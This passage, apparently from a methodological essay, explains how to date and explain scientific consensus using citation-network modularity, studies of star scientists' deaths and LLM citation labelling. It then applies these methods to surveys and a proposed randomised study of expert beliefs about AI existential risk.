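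Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither was biased towards pessimism about technology in general. Both expected far more progress in green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

In the tournament, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. This does not support the conclusion that the people who were right about AI's progress are probably right about its dangers. But the evidence is weak, because the participants were too similar in accuracy, and too few questions had resolved, to reveal a modest relationship.

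A simple decomposition explains why a relationship might not exist. If only powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, then:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe | powerful AI)

In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median forecasts were a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.12% chance that it causes a catastrophe by then. The concerned group's were 88% and 20%. These imply that if powerful AI arrives by 2100, the chance of catastrophe is 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. A sceptic who became certain that powerful AI was coming would therefore only go from 0.12% to 0.13%. The groups disagreed almost entirely about what happens after it arrives, which scores on mathematics tests can't settle: whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

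Speed still matters, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. In the panel's ninth wave, experts forecast the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their median forecast for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. Evidence of fast progress should therefore raise a typical expert's estimate considerably but leave it well below 50%. Panellists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before anything on that scale could happen.

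These answers are also forecasts, conditional on the speed of AI progress. If the panel still exists in 2030, its organisers can ask the same experts again and see whether each has changed their view as much as they said they would.

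## Dating consensus from citations and publications

Published papers are already dated, so an investigator can compare when a field reached agreement and when the relevant evidence appeared, without waiting years for forecasters to restate their views.

Suppose that nearly every paper on a solvent since 2008 describes it as a cause of cancer, but the first large study of exposed workers came out in 2015. That study can't explain why toxicologists already agreed. They may have relied on earlier and weaker evidence, such as animal tests, or on something other than evidence. Or suppose that toxicologists began to publish doubts about the claim only after the field's leader retired, although nobody had produced new data. Evidence alone would not explain that timing.

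### Measuring how divided a literature is

Shwed and Bearman (2010) proposed a way to date consensus without asking experts to judge the literature in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*. They started from the sociologist Bruno Latour's image of an accepted fact as a black box, which researchers use without looking inside. They argued that as a consensus forms, divisions within the literature should matter less to the overall pattern of citations.

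The sociologists adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, later applied the method (jimi adams writes the name without capitals). It has six steps:

1. Search a database for papers on the question and record which ones cite which.
2. For each year, build a network of the papers from that year and the years just before it. The typical age of the works that researchers cite determines how many years to include.
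3. Use an algorithm to divide the network into communities, meaning groups of papers with many citations inside them and few between them.
4. Calculate the network's modularity, which measures how strongly it divides into those communities.
5. Divide the result by the logarithm of the number of papers, because modularity depends on the size of the network.
6. Plot the score over time and treat a lasting fall as a sign of consensus.

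If the direction of citations is ignored, modularity is:

Q = sum over all communities of [L/m − (d/2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the network, L is the number inside a community, and d is the number of link-ends attached to that community's papers. The first term is the share of links that fall inside the community. The second is the share that would fall there if the same papers had formed their links at random.

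Take six papers in two groups of three. Each paper has a link to both of the others in its group, and a single link joins the groups. That makes seven links, three of them inside each group, and each group has seven of the 14 link-ends:

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 0.36

If three links join the groups, pairing each paper with one in the other group, Q falls to 2 × [3/9 − (9/18)²] = 0.17. If every paper is linked to every other, the best division is to leave all six in one community, and Q is zero. The course slides *Clusters* illustrate the method with a network of rival camps (Q = 0.5) and a network in consensus (Q = 0.05).

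Modularity often rises as networks grow, and the adjustment for size is meant to offset that. Where modularity doesn't rise, the adjustment makes growth alone look like the beginning of a consensus. For example, if a literature grows from 1,000 papers to 10,000 while its modularity stays the same, the adjusted score falls by a quarter.

### Smoking, coffee, climate and vaccines

Shwed and Bearman tried the method on claims that scientists now accept, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. They then applied it to two questions they classed as contested at the time, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines cause autism. In *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012), they describe three patterns:

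| Pattern | What researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral | Answer a question quickly, then move on to new ones that the answer raises | Climate change |
| Cyclical | Keep returning to the old question | Smoking in the 1950s |
| Flat | Keep responding to irrelevant criticism from outside the field | Vaccines and autism |

In a spiral, modularity stays low because papers on the new questions all cite the same core. When the line is flat, modularity never falls, so there is no date to compare with the evidence. The vaccine case also shows that the public can argue loudly about a question that researchers do not dispute.

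The dates can help show whether an official statement produced a consensus or followed one. According to Adams and Light, the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking came before modularity had settled. Some later agreement could therefore have been deference to the report, although the same evidence could also have led to both. The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came well after the literature had settled, so deference to that particular report can't explain how the consensus arose.

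### Citations that disagree

Researchers also cite papers to attack them. In *Detecting communities through network data*, Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) objected that Shwed and Bearman counted every citation as a friendly tie and took a lack of citations as disagreement. Suppose all the papers in the six-paper example are linked to one another, but the nine links between the two groups are rebuttals. Modularity is zero, just as it would be if all the papers agreed, even though the literature is split into two hostile camps.

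Epidemiologists and cell biologists may both accept that a solvent causes cancer but seldom cite each other, so a citation network can put them in separate communities even though they agree. Bruggeman and his colleagues concluded that communities found from citation links are specialised subfields. They extended modularity, a measure used to detect communities, to include negative ties, such as citations that express disagreement. They showed that even the small proportion of negative ties common in science changed the communities significantly.

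Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood the purpose of the communities. They also called the proposed remedy self-defeating, because an expert would have to decide which citations were negative, and the method was meant to assess a literature without relying on such judgments.

The reply explains why the measure leaves out the content of citations, but it doesn't show that the measure separates agreement from specialisation. The settled cases offer some support, since the method found declining divisions where a consensus is known to have formed. An investigator also needs to know how often modularity falls without a scientific consensus, as it did in HIV/AIDS research. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* reports that modularity in that field generally rose between 1988 and 2008 but dropped sharply in the late 1990s, around the time that the two journals under study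 began labelling articles by discipline.

Review articles might have a similar effect. McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, found that reviews substantially transform the research they cover. If everyone starts citing the same review, the literature will look more united whether or not anyone has changed their mind. A citation network can also look united because critical papers receive hardly any citations, as in the muscle-disease literature that Greenberg mapped.

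### Children of same-sex couples

In 2013, while the US Supreme Court was hearing two cases on same-sex marriage, Justice Antonin Scalia said that sociologists disagreed considerably about how children of same-sex couples fare. The American Sociological Association told the court that parents' sex made no difference to children's wellbeing. To find out whether researchers agreed, adams and Light built citation networks from 19,430 publications.

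Modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell sharply until the mid-1990s and then stayed low, a pattern the researchers classed as a spiral. But their search had also picked up irrelevant work, such as studies of same-sex twins, so they built new networks from the works cited in three briefs to the court and a statement in the journal *Pediatrics*, following the citations one, two or three steps outwards. These smaller networks, with 523 to 2,912 publications, showed the same pattern, except that the fall came later in the networks closest to the starting works. The date of the consensus is therefore uncertain by several years. The article puts it after the mid-1990s in one place and in the early twenty-first century in another.

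Modularity also doesn't show what a field agrees on, so adams and Light read the most-cited tenth of papers from four periods. Those from the period ending in 1985 relied mostly on interviews with small samples and reached mixed conclusions. By 1990, researchers were increasingly comparing single parents of different sexualities, to separate the effect of a parent's sexuality from that of divorce, and were finding no difference. The most-cited later papers overwhelmingly agreed.

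Better comparisons arrived while the divisions were shrinking, as one would expect if evidence was driving the change. Professional bodies issued their statements much too late to have caused it. However, the timing could have been the same if the people who chose to enter the field already expected to find no difference.

The sociologist Mark Regnerus and other critics argued that the consensus was premature because few studies used samples representative of the population. By that standard, it did form before the decisive evidence. But Adams and Light report that when other researchers reanalysed Regnerus's own survey data, which met the standard, the results supported the consensus. A field can agree too early and still be right, and people on different sides may disagree about which evidence was decisive.

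### Language models that read citations

The remedy Bruggeman and his co-authors propose requires someone to read and label thousands of citations. Language models can now do that, although people still have to check a sample of the labels.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, had a model read 63,944 citation passages in computational linguistics papers. It labelled 21% as supporting the cited work, 19% as contrasting with it and 60% as merely mentioning it. They compared its labels with the majority view of three human readers and obtained a kappa of 0.60. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If the model and the readers used the three labels equally often, they would agree by chance 0.21² + 0.19² + 0.60² = 44% of the time, so a kappa of 0.60 means they agreed on about 44 + 0.60 × 56 = 78% of passages. (The paper's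 limitations section nevertheless describes the labels as not validated against human judgment.)

"Contrasting" also covers any older method that a new paper claims to improve on, even if nobody disputes the older paper's findings.

A harder task is to judge whether a cited paper supports the claim attached to it. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026) reports F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. The best model without special training scored 84 out of 100 for detecting contradictions in one collection of claims, but no such model scored above 24 in another.

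Most research has tested whether models can identify a citation's purpose, such as giving background or borrowing a method. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas and colleagues, 2025) reports an average F1 of 78 from prompting a model and 87 from training it on labelled examples. On the same benchmark, *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (Bezerra and Amancio, 2026) reports 76 with prompts and 85 with small trained classifiers. On a second benchmark, with six categories instead of three, prompting scored 62 and the trained classifiers 70. The prompted models in the 2026 paper were fairly small, so today's best may do better. But a model that can identify a borrowed method may still miss a politely worded objection.

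Modest error rates matter because criticism is often rare. Suppose 5% of citations are critical, and a model correctly flags 60% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will label 7.75% of citations as critical, and more than three-fifths of those labels will be wrong. If a few negative ties can change how the network divides into communities, these errors could make the analysis show camps that don't exist.

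Language models may also be changing the citation patterns they are supposed to measure. Liu and colleagues removed citation sentences from papers and had six models write replacements. Only 11–17% of the replacements were contrasting, compared with 19% of the originals. When the original was contrasting, the replacement kept that stance at most about half the time. The models also favoured more popular and older papers overall. If researchers accepted such drafts unedited, literatures would contain less criticism and more citations to the same core papers, and both changes would look like growing consensus. The experiment didn't test how much researchers correct what a model writes.

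### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that new truths triumph because their opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. From a list of 12,935 elite scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Half were 61 or younger, and about 41% died suddenly.

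An algorithm used keywords, titles and abstracts to collect other papers on the same topic as each of a star's recent papers as head of a laboratory. It ignored citations and co-authorship so that it could find researchers who had no connection with the star. This produced 3,076 small subfields, which Azoulay and his co-authors matched with 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive. In each match, the two stars were of similar age, and their papers had appeared in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations.

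The effect of a death is roughly:

(output after ÷ output before, where the star died) ÷ (output after ÷ output before, in matched subfields) − 1

For example, if output fell by 10% in the matched subfields but by only 2.3% where the star had died, the effect would be 0.977 ÷ 0.9 − 1, or about +8.6%. The study's estimates, which leave out the stars' own papers, were:

| | Papers | Grants from the US National Institutes of Health |
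|---|---|---|
| Star's former co-authors | −20.7% | −23% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% | +12% |
| Total | +5.2% (not significant) | +5% (not significant) |

Outsiders' output of papers in the most-cited 1% rose by 38%, but their output of rarely cited papers hardly changed. They worked on the subfield's main topics but drew on different earlier research, and most of the growth came from papers that didn't cite the star. The two kinds of subfield had followed similar paths before the deaths, which makes it more likely that the deaths caused the difference.

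Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a leading figure was itself a deterrent to outsiders. The stars don't seem to have kept them out directly, since fewer than 1% of the stars were serving on a panel that reviewed grant applications when they died. There is evidence of gatekeeping by the stars' surviving collaborators, because fewer outsiders entered when those collaborators were in a position to limit access to funding or journals. Tightly knit fields also seemed harder to enter.

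None of this proves that the stars were wrong. The study counted papers and grants, not beliefs, and a newcomer can accept everything a star claimed while bringing a new technique. A high citation count shows that other scientists found a paper useful, not that earlier work was false. Some outsiders may have avoided the subfield because they expected the star to solve its problems first. Azoulay and his co-authors also note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories.

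An investigator could measure beliefs more directly by classifying what papers said about a star scientist's main claim before and after the scientist's death. If researchers already in the field became more critical without new evidence, that would suggest earlier deference or conformity. If only newcomers were critical, the earlier agreement may have come from selection.

### Why the dates can mislead

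Publications record a change of mind late. A toxicologist persuaded at a conference in 2010 might submit a paper in 2011, see it printed in 2012 and receive the first citations in 2013. Citation networks that each cover several years of papers add to the delay. If a whole field changed its mind in 2010 and each network covered eight years, papers from before the change would not all drop out until 2018, even if new papers were published instantly. Evidence also circulates before it is published, so experts who seem to have agreed a year before a study appeared may have heard its results in a talk.

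Researchers, reviewers and editors decide what gets published. If doubters stop submitting papers, or journals reject their papers, the published papers can come to agree while many people in the field remain unconvinced. A confidential survey from the same period could reveal this, but few fields have one.

Even an exact date for a consensus doesn't show why people agreed. Suppose agreement comes before the main study in 20% of evidence-driven fields and 50% of conformist ones. If the consensus starts with a 50% chance of being evidence-driven, finding that agreement came first lowers that chance to 29% (a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4). Finding that the study came first raises it to only 62% (a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6).

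### Forum posts and preprints

Much of the argument about AI risk appeared in forum posts and preprints, so a search of journal databases would miss it. An investigator would have to collect posts, comments, preprints and reports, and count hyperlinks and mentions by name as citations. Where writers give no references, the wording of their texts may help. The sociologist McFarland and co-authors compared the degree of consensus in eight disciplines using only the language of published articles.

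The choice of sites could decide the result. A network built from forums where most people worry about AI risk, or from a circle of sceptics, would show agreement partly because of who writes there. In *Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses*, Beers, Nguyễn and colleagues examined 5 million Twitter posts about face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic and coded by hand the sources that people cited. Science communicators, including both mainstream journalists and conspiracy theorists, had turned the evidence into two opposing consensuses, each of which would have looked settled by itself.

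One advantage of online writing is that posts appear within days and usually carry an exact date. But authors can edit or delete them, so the investigator needs archived copies, and the first version of any preprint. Readers' votes and moderators' decisions, rather than peer review, determine what people see. Stance classifiers would also need checking against new human labels, since a sarcastic comment looks little like a sentence in a journal.

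If a prominent writer, worried or sceptical, stops posting, that would be the equivalent of a star researcher's death. It is weaker evidence, since a writer may leave because the community has begun to disagree with them.

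## Applying the methods to beliefs about AI risk

Published texts show what people in the debate over AI risk were willing to say and when, but not what they thought in private or what changed their minds. A study that combined several of the earlier methods could find out more. It should examine low estimates of the risk as closely as high ones, because people can conform to either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 55% of the 671 AI researchers asked in 2023 thought concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Someone who works among such colleagues and is worried about AI risk has a reason to hide it.

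### One study from start to finish

The investigators could recruit about 200 people from each of four groups: AI safety researchers, other machine learning researchers, superforecasters, and sceptics who have publicly argued that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

1. Define the claims and the groups. The main claim could be that AI will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Separate questions would cover when powerful AI will arrive, how likely a catastrophe is if it does, and whether governments should slow its development, since people can support a slowdown for other reasons. Written rules should settle who belongs to each group.
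2. Register the predictions. Before anyone answers, the investigators publish what they expect to see under each source of agreement, how they will analyse the data, and what likelihood ratio they will give each possible finding.
3. Collect private forecasts and reasons. Working alone, participants state their independent impression and their all-things-considered view. They also explain where each reason came from, predict their colleagues' answers, and say which future events would change their minds and by how much.
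4. Randomise evidence and attribution. One coin toss decides whether a participant reads a new study now or later. Another decides whether an argument carries its well-known author's name. Participants then give their probabilities again.
5. Reveal other people's views. Each participant sees five real forecasts, drawn at random from their own group. By chance, some people will see mostly high forecasts and others mostly low ones, so nobody has to invent any. A third coin toss decides whether colleagues will see the participant's revised forecast with a name attached.
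6. Follow everyone for several years, including people who change jobs or leave the field.

The coin tosses are independent, so all 200 members of a group can take part in all three comparisons. Each side of a comparison then has 100 people, enough to detect a 10-point difference, as in the proposed experiment with authors' names. If only 50 sceptics agreed to take part, the difference would have to be about 20 points to be detected.

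The study could make its last step much cheaper by using an existing panel. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters every month.

The investigators choose the committed sceptics for their beliefs, so agreement within that group proves nothing. The investigators can still find out how the sceptics reached their view and what changes their minds.

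### What each source predicts

| Measure | Evidence | Deference | Conformity | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of people's reasons | Separate studies and arguments that members have checked | A few trusted people | Vague reasons, or reasons found after adopting the view | Reasons people had before they joined |
| Response to new evidence | About as large as people said it would be | Small until trusted people respond | Small if the evidence contradicts the group | No clear prediction |
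| Effect of a well-known name | Shrinks as readers see more of the content | Large, even in private | Larger when colleagues will see the verdict | No clear prediction |
| Effect of seeing colleagues' forecasts | Depends on the reasons behind them | Movement towards the most trusted people | Movement towards the majority, mainly in signed answers | Small, because members already agreed |
| Signed and anonymous answers | Match | Match | Signed answers are closer to the group's view | Match |
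| Changes over time | Follow relevant discoveries | Follow trusted people | Follow changes in the cost of dissent | The average shifts as people come and go, but individuals stay put |
| People who leave | Keep the view unless the evidence changes | Keep it while they trust the same people | Often drop it after leaving | Doubted it before they left |

Signed and anonymous answers should match unless the agreement comes from conformity. A match therefore counts against conformity but doesn't distinguish between evidence, deference and selection. For that, the investigators need the rows on people's reasons and on changes over time. Most communities will show a mixture of sources, and the four groups may differ. For example, superforecasters might defer to one another about AI, while the sceptics might mostly have reached their view before they met.

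### Adding up the results

Suppose the study finds three things about one community. Members' forecasts are closer to the majority's when signed than when anonymous, a well-known name on an argument makes it more convincing even to people who have read the whole argument, and members move towards the majority when they see the majority's forecasts. Suppose too that each finding is twice as likely in a conformist community as in an evidence-driven one.

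If the findings are independent within each kind of community, their likelihood ratios multiply:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

An investigator who began at even odds would end at 8 to 1, or 89%, in favour of conformity.

But one confounder could have produced all three. Members who don't understand the technical questions might answer carelessly when anonymous, lean on famous names and follow the majority, without fearing anyone. Suppose 80% of conformist communities and 40% of evidence-driven ones have this weakness, and that the three findings always appear together when a community has it and never otherwise. The ratio for all three is then:

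0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2

The investigator ends at odds of only 2 to 1, or 67%. Once the first finding appears, the other two are certain to follow under either explanation, so they add no further evidence.

Real findings usually overlap only in part. The correct method is to estimate how much more likely each finding is under conformity than under evidence-driven consensus, given the findings already counted, and then multiply these ratios. If the ratios are 2, 1.4 and 1.2, their product is about 3.4, which gives a 77% probability of conformity when the prior odds are even.

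The investigators can reduce the problem by testing participants' technical knowledge and comparing people with similar scores. They could also take each measure from a different third of the participants. One person's carelessness would then affect only one measure, but each comparison would include fewer people, and a weakness shared by the whole community would still affect all three. Findings that the consensus is driven by evidence need the same caution.

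### Who answers

Most AI researchers don't respond to surveys. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe one of the largest, which they ran in the summer of 2024. They invited 99,516 people who had published papers in AI and related fields. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and 4,260 were included in the analysis. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, but the rate is 4.3% if only the people in the analysis are counted.

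Grace and colleagues had a higher response rate, 15%. If half of their respondents hold a view, anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5% of the people they invited could in principle hold it, depending on the views of the 85% who didn't answer.

A bias that large is unlikely. Grace leads AI Impacts, the project that runs the survey, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried volunteers did not produce the median, but weaker evidence about sceptics who refuse to take part.

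Some sceptics do refuse to answer surveys. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI research, called a questionnaire from 2012 and 2013 biased and "a waste of time". According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which reports the survey, the organisers picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email to find out what they thought, but only three replied.

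A better-funded attempt could work. Suppose the investigators pick 200 non-respondents at random, offer them several times the usual payment and get answers from 60%. Those who still refuse would represent 0.85 × 0.4 = 34% of those invited. Ignoring sampling error, the range of possible results would shrink from 85 percentage points to 34.

### Who joins the field

Even if everyone in the field answered a survey, the results would still depend on who enters the field and who stays. Suppose 200 of 1,000 doctoral students worry about AI risk. If 10% of the worried students and 1% of the others go into AI safety, the field gains 20 worried newcomers and 8 unworried ones. The worried then make up 71% of the newcomers, compared with 20% of the students. If half of the unworried newcomers later leave, the worried share rises to 83% without anyone changing their mind.

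A similar process can produce optimism about what AI will achieve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since they are more likely to have entered it.

Even the audience for a single evening event is self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment before it began. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. Differences in wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap.

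Selection also makes it hard to interpret the link between knowledge and concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who study them, or perhaps people study them because they are already worried. The fourth step of the study would help distinguish these explanations, because it chooses at random who reads the evidence.

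Researchers could measure selection directly by surveying students before they choose a specialism and continuing to survey those who leave. They could also study an AI safety training programme that had more qualified applicants than places and chose among them by lottery. The winners and losers would have been equally keen at the start, so a later difference in their beliefs would show the effect of joining, but not whether arguments or social pressure caused it. Students may also choose the field because they have weighed the evidence carefully, so it would be useful to record what they had read beforehand.

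### What the questions mean

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can matter more than the differences between groups. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

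The answer format also affected the forecasts. Some researchers gave a probability for each of several dates, and others gave a date for each of several probabilities. On the question about tasks, the first group's answers put the 50% date 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. Only 3% of the answers named existential risk, and another 4% concerned alignment and control. In the 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The results are compatible, because someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still worry most about criminals using AI next year. But a journalist could use either figure to describe what AI researchers think.

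The combined study should therefore randomly assign participants to different question wordings and compare groups only on answers to the same wording. It should also ask the open question first, so that the other questions don't influence the answers.

A more basic mistake affected the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. In November 2025, the institute published these predicted percentages as probabilities, so the average expert seemed to give rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

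That month, a reader pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure of it should both answer 30%. The institute had corrected the report by early December, and it now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

The expected share and the most likely share can differ greatly. Suppose a panellist sees a 51% chance of an advance so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 49% chance of so little progress that nobody will. The expected share is 51%, but the most likely share is 100%, and the question did not specify which to give.

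The combined study could easily repeat this mistake, since it asks people both for their own forecasts and for predictions of their colleagues' answers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) also collected such predictions, asking AI researchers what their peers and the public would say about AI and subjective experience. The safest course is to put the two kinds of question on separate pages and test the questions first. AI Impacts had people think aloud as they answered draft questions, which could reveal that they had understood a question differently than intended.

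### Forecasts with no answer key

The expert panel asked about votes because anyone can count the panel's choices in 2030, while nobody can objectively settle which scenario best matches the world. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to score, because nobody would be alive to score them if extinction happened.

One remedy is to add questions that can be answered soon. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, collected forecasts for 2025 and then checked them. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that it hopes to identify its most accurate panellists and see what they believe about other topics.

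These scores help with questions about the pace of progress but may not help with questions about catastrophe, since short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to long-run risk estimates in the 2022 tournament. The study can avoid this problem by scoring whether participants update as far as they said they would, which doesn't require knowing whether a catastrophe will happen.

### When everyone hears the same news

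When a new AI model is released, worried and sceptical researchers see it on the same day. If their forecasts all rise the following week, each researcher may have responded to the model independently, or they may have been influenced by one another's reactions.

Events in September 2026 show how hard it is to tell evidence-driven consensus from social conformity. On 8 September, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI soon issued warnings too. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

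They may all have been responding to the same advances in AI, or some may have deferred to people they respect. Coxon's account suggests preference falsification, since he wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private. If so, his resignation may have worked like the retiring toxicologist's remark, which made it easier for others to admit what they already thought. Journalists may also have sought out people who had been giving such warnings for years.

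Private forecasts from that August would have helped separate these explanations. If the people who spoke out had already given high probabilities anonymously, the resignation changed only what they said publicly. The study should therefore collect forecasts at regular intervals, so there is always a recent set from before any surprise.

Separate surveys of different people are a poor way to tell whether researchers have changed their minds. In 2023, 35% of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Many researchers may have changed their minds between the two surveys, but the results can't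 establish this because the questions and respondents differed. Even a series that keeps the same questions, such as the one continued in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, compares averages and can't show which individuals changed their minds.

Randomisation can also measure part of a new model's effect on beliefs. The investigators could have a random half of the participants spend a day testing the model soon after its release, and the other half do so a month later. Suppose that just before the second half starts testing, the first half's estimates of the risk have risen by 7 points and the second half's by 4. Testing the model added about 3 points, and the other 4 came from everything both halves had seen, including each other's reactions.

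### Small fields and careers

Anonymity is difficult in a field where people know each other. Suppose a field has 400 members and a survey asks for their employer (ten options), seniority (four) and region (five). That makes 200 combinations, with an average of two people in each, so a colleague with access to the data could often identify someone. A favourite example or phrase in a respondent's written reasons can also reveal who they are.

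Investigators should record only what the analysis needs and publish no figures for groups of fewer than about ten people. To follow people over time, they have to link each person's answers, but an organisation outside the field can hold the key that matches names to answers. Someone outside the field could also reword the reasons people give before any colleague reads them.

Anonymity matters because jobs and grants can depend on what people say. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement issued by employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. It has 1,171 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. A junior employee who sees a senior manager's name on the list may feel free to sign or obliged to. An investigator can't tell from the number of signatures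 how many people felt obliged to sign, or how many privately agreed but declined to sign. The investigator could use an anonymous survey to ask a random sample of employees whether they support the statement and how they think signing it would affect their careers.

Differences between employers are just as ambiguous. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. The company researchers may have seen better evidence inside their laboratories. They may also own shares that rise when people expect such growth, or have joined because they already expected rapid progress. Academics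 have interests of their own, since their skills and grants may lose value if a few companies can automate research.

Researchers who leave an AI company offer a partial test, because they remember what they saw there but no longer depend on it for a salary. If their private forecasts stay the same while their public statements change, their former jobs had probably constrained what they said. But some still hold shares or are bound by confidentiality agreements. People who resign are also not typical of those who stay, so the investigators should compare each leaver's answers with that person's earlier ones rather than with those of current employees.

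### Participants and investigators

Experts on AI risk will probably guess what the study is about, and those who realise it is looking for conformity may deliberately ignore the majority. To make this less likely, the invitation can truthfully describe the study as research on how experts form judgments about technology, and the questionnaire can include arguments about other subjects, such as nuclear power. Afterwards, the investigators can ask participants what they thought the study was testing and check whether those who guessed correctly answered differently. They should then tell participants the full purpose.

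The investigators have views and careers too. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on reducing AI risk, helped pay for the survey by Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please funders because money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative risks. Each team has criticised the other's methods.

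That does not make either team's results wrong, but the combined study would be more convincing if worried and sceptical investigators designed it together and agreed beforehand which results would count against each side's view. They could also have statisticians analyse the data with the four groups labelled only A, B, C and D. Publishing the data would let critics check the work, but in a small field it could reveal who took part. A compromise is to let approved critics analyse the data on a secure computer.

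### AI as a shared source

Many participants may get their answers from the same AI system. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) adapts the 1992 cascade model to this situation. In the model, some people receive the same signal from a shared AI, the others each have an independent signal, and nobody can see who used the AI.

Yiqun Wang identifies two opposing effects. The shared signal makes a run of identical choices more likely, which encourages herding. But people who know about the AI realise that such a run may contain one signal repeated many times, so they give it less weight. Which effect wins depends on how accurate the AI is:

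| The AI compared with independent signals | Result |
|---|---|
| Less accurate | Wrong cascades become more likely if more than half of people use the AI. If few do, they can become less likely. |
| Somewhat more accurate | Improving the AI can make a wrong cascade more likely. |
| Much more accurate | The group is wrong exactly as often as the AI is. |

The last case begins when the AI is more reliable than two agreeing independent signals. If q is the accuracy of an independent signal, the threshold is:

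q² ÷ [q² + (1 − q)²]

For the toxicologists, whose tests are right two times in three, this is (4/9) ÷ (5/9) = 80%. If they shared an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would settle on the wrong answer 10% of the time instead of 20%, but an outsider could do equally well by asking the AI. The error rate is the same whether a tenth of the toxicologists use the AI or nine-tenths, because others recognise its signal as soon as one user contradicts the run, and no single test can then outweigh that signal.

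In the middle case, a slightly better AI can lock the group into an answer before enough independent signals have emerged. Wang finds that when independent signals are right 70% of the time and a tenth of people use the AI, there are some levels of AI accuracy at which a small improvement raises the chance of a wrong cascade by three or four percentage points.

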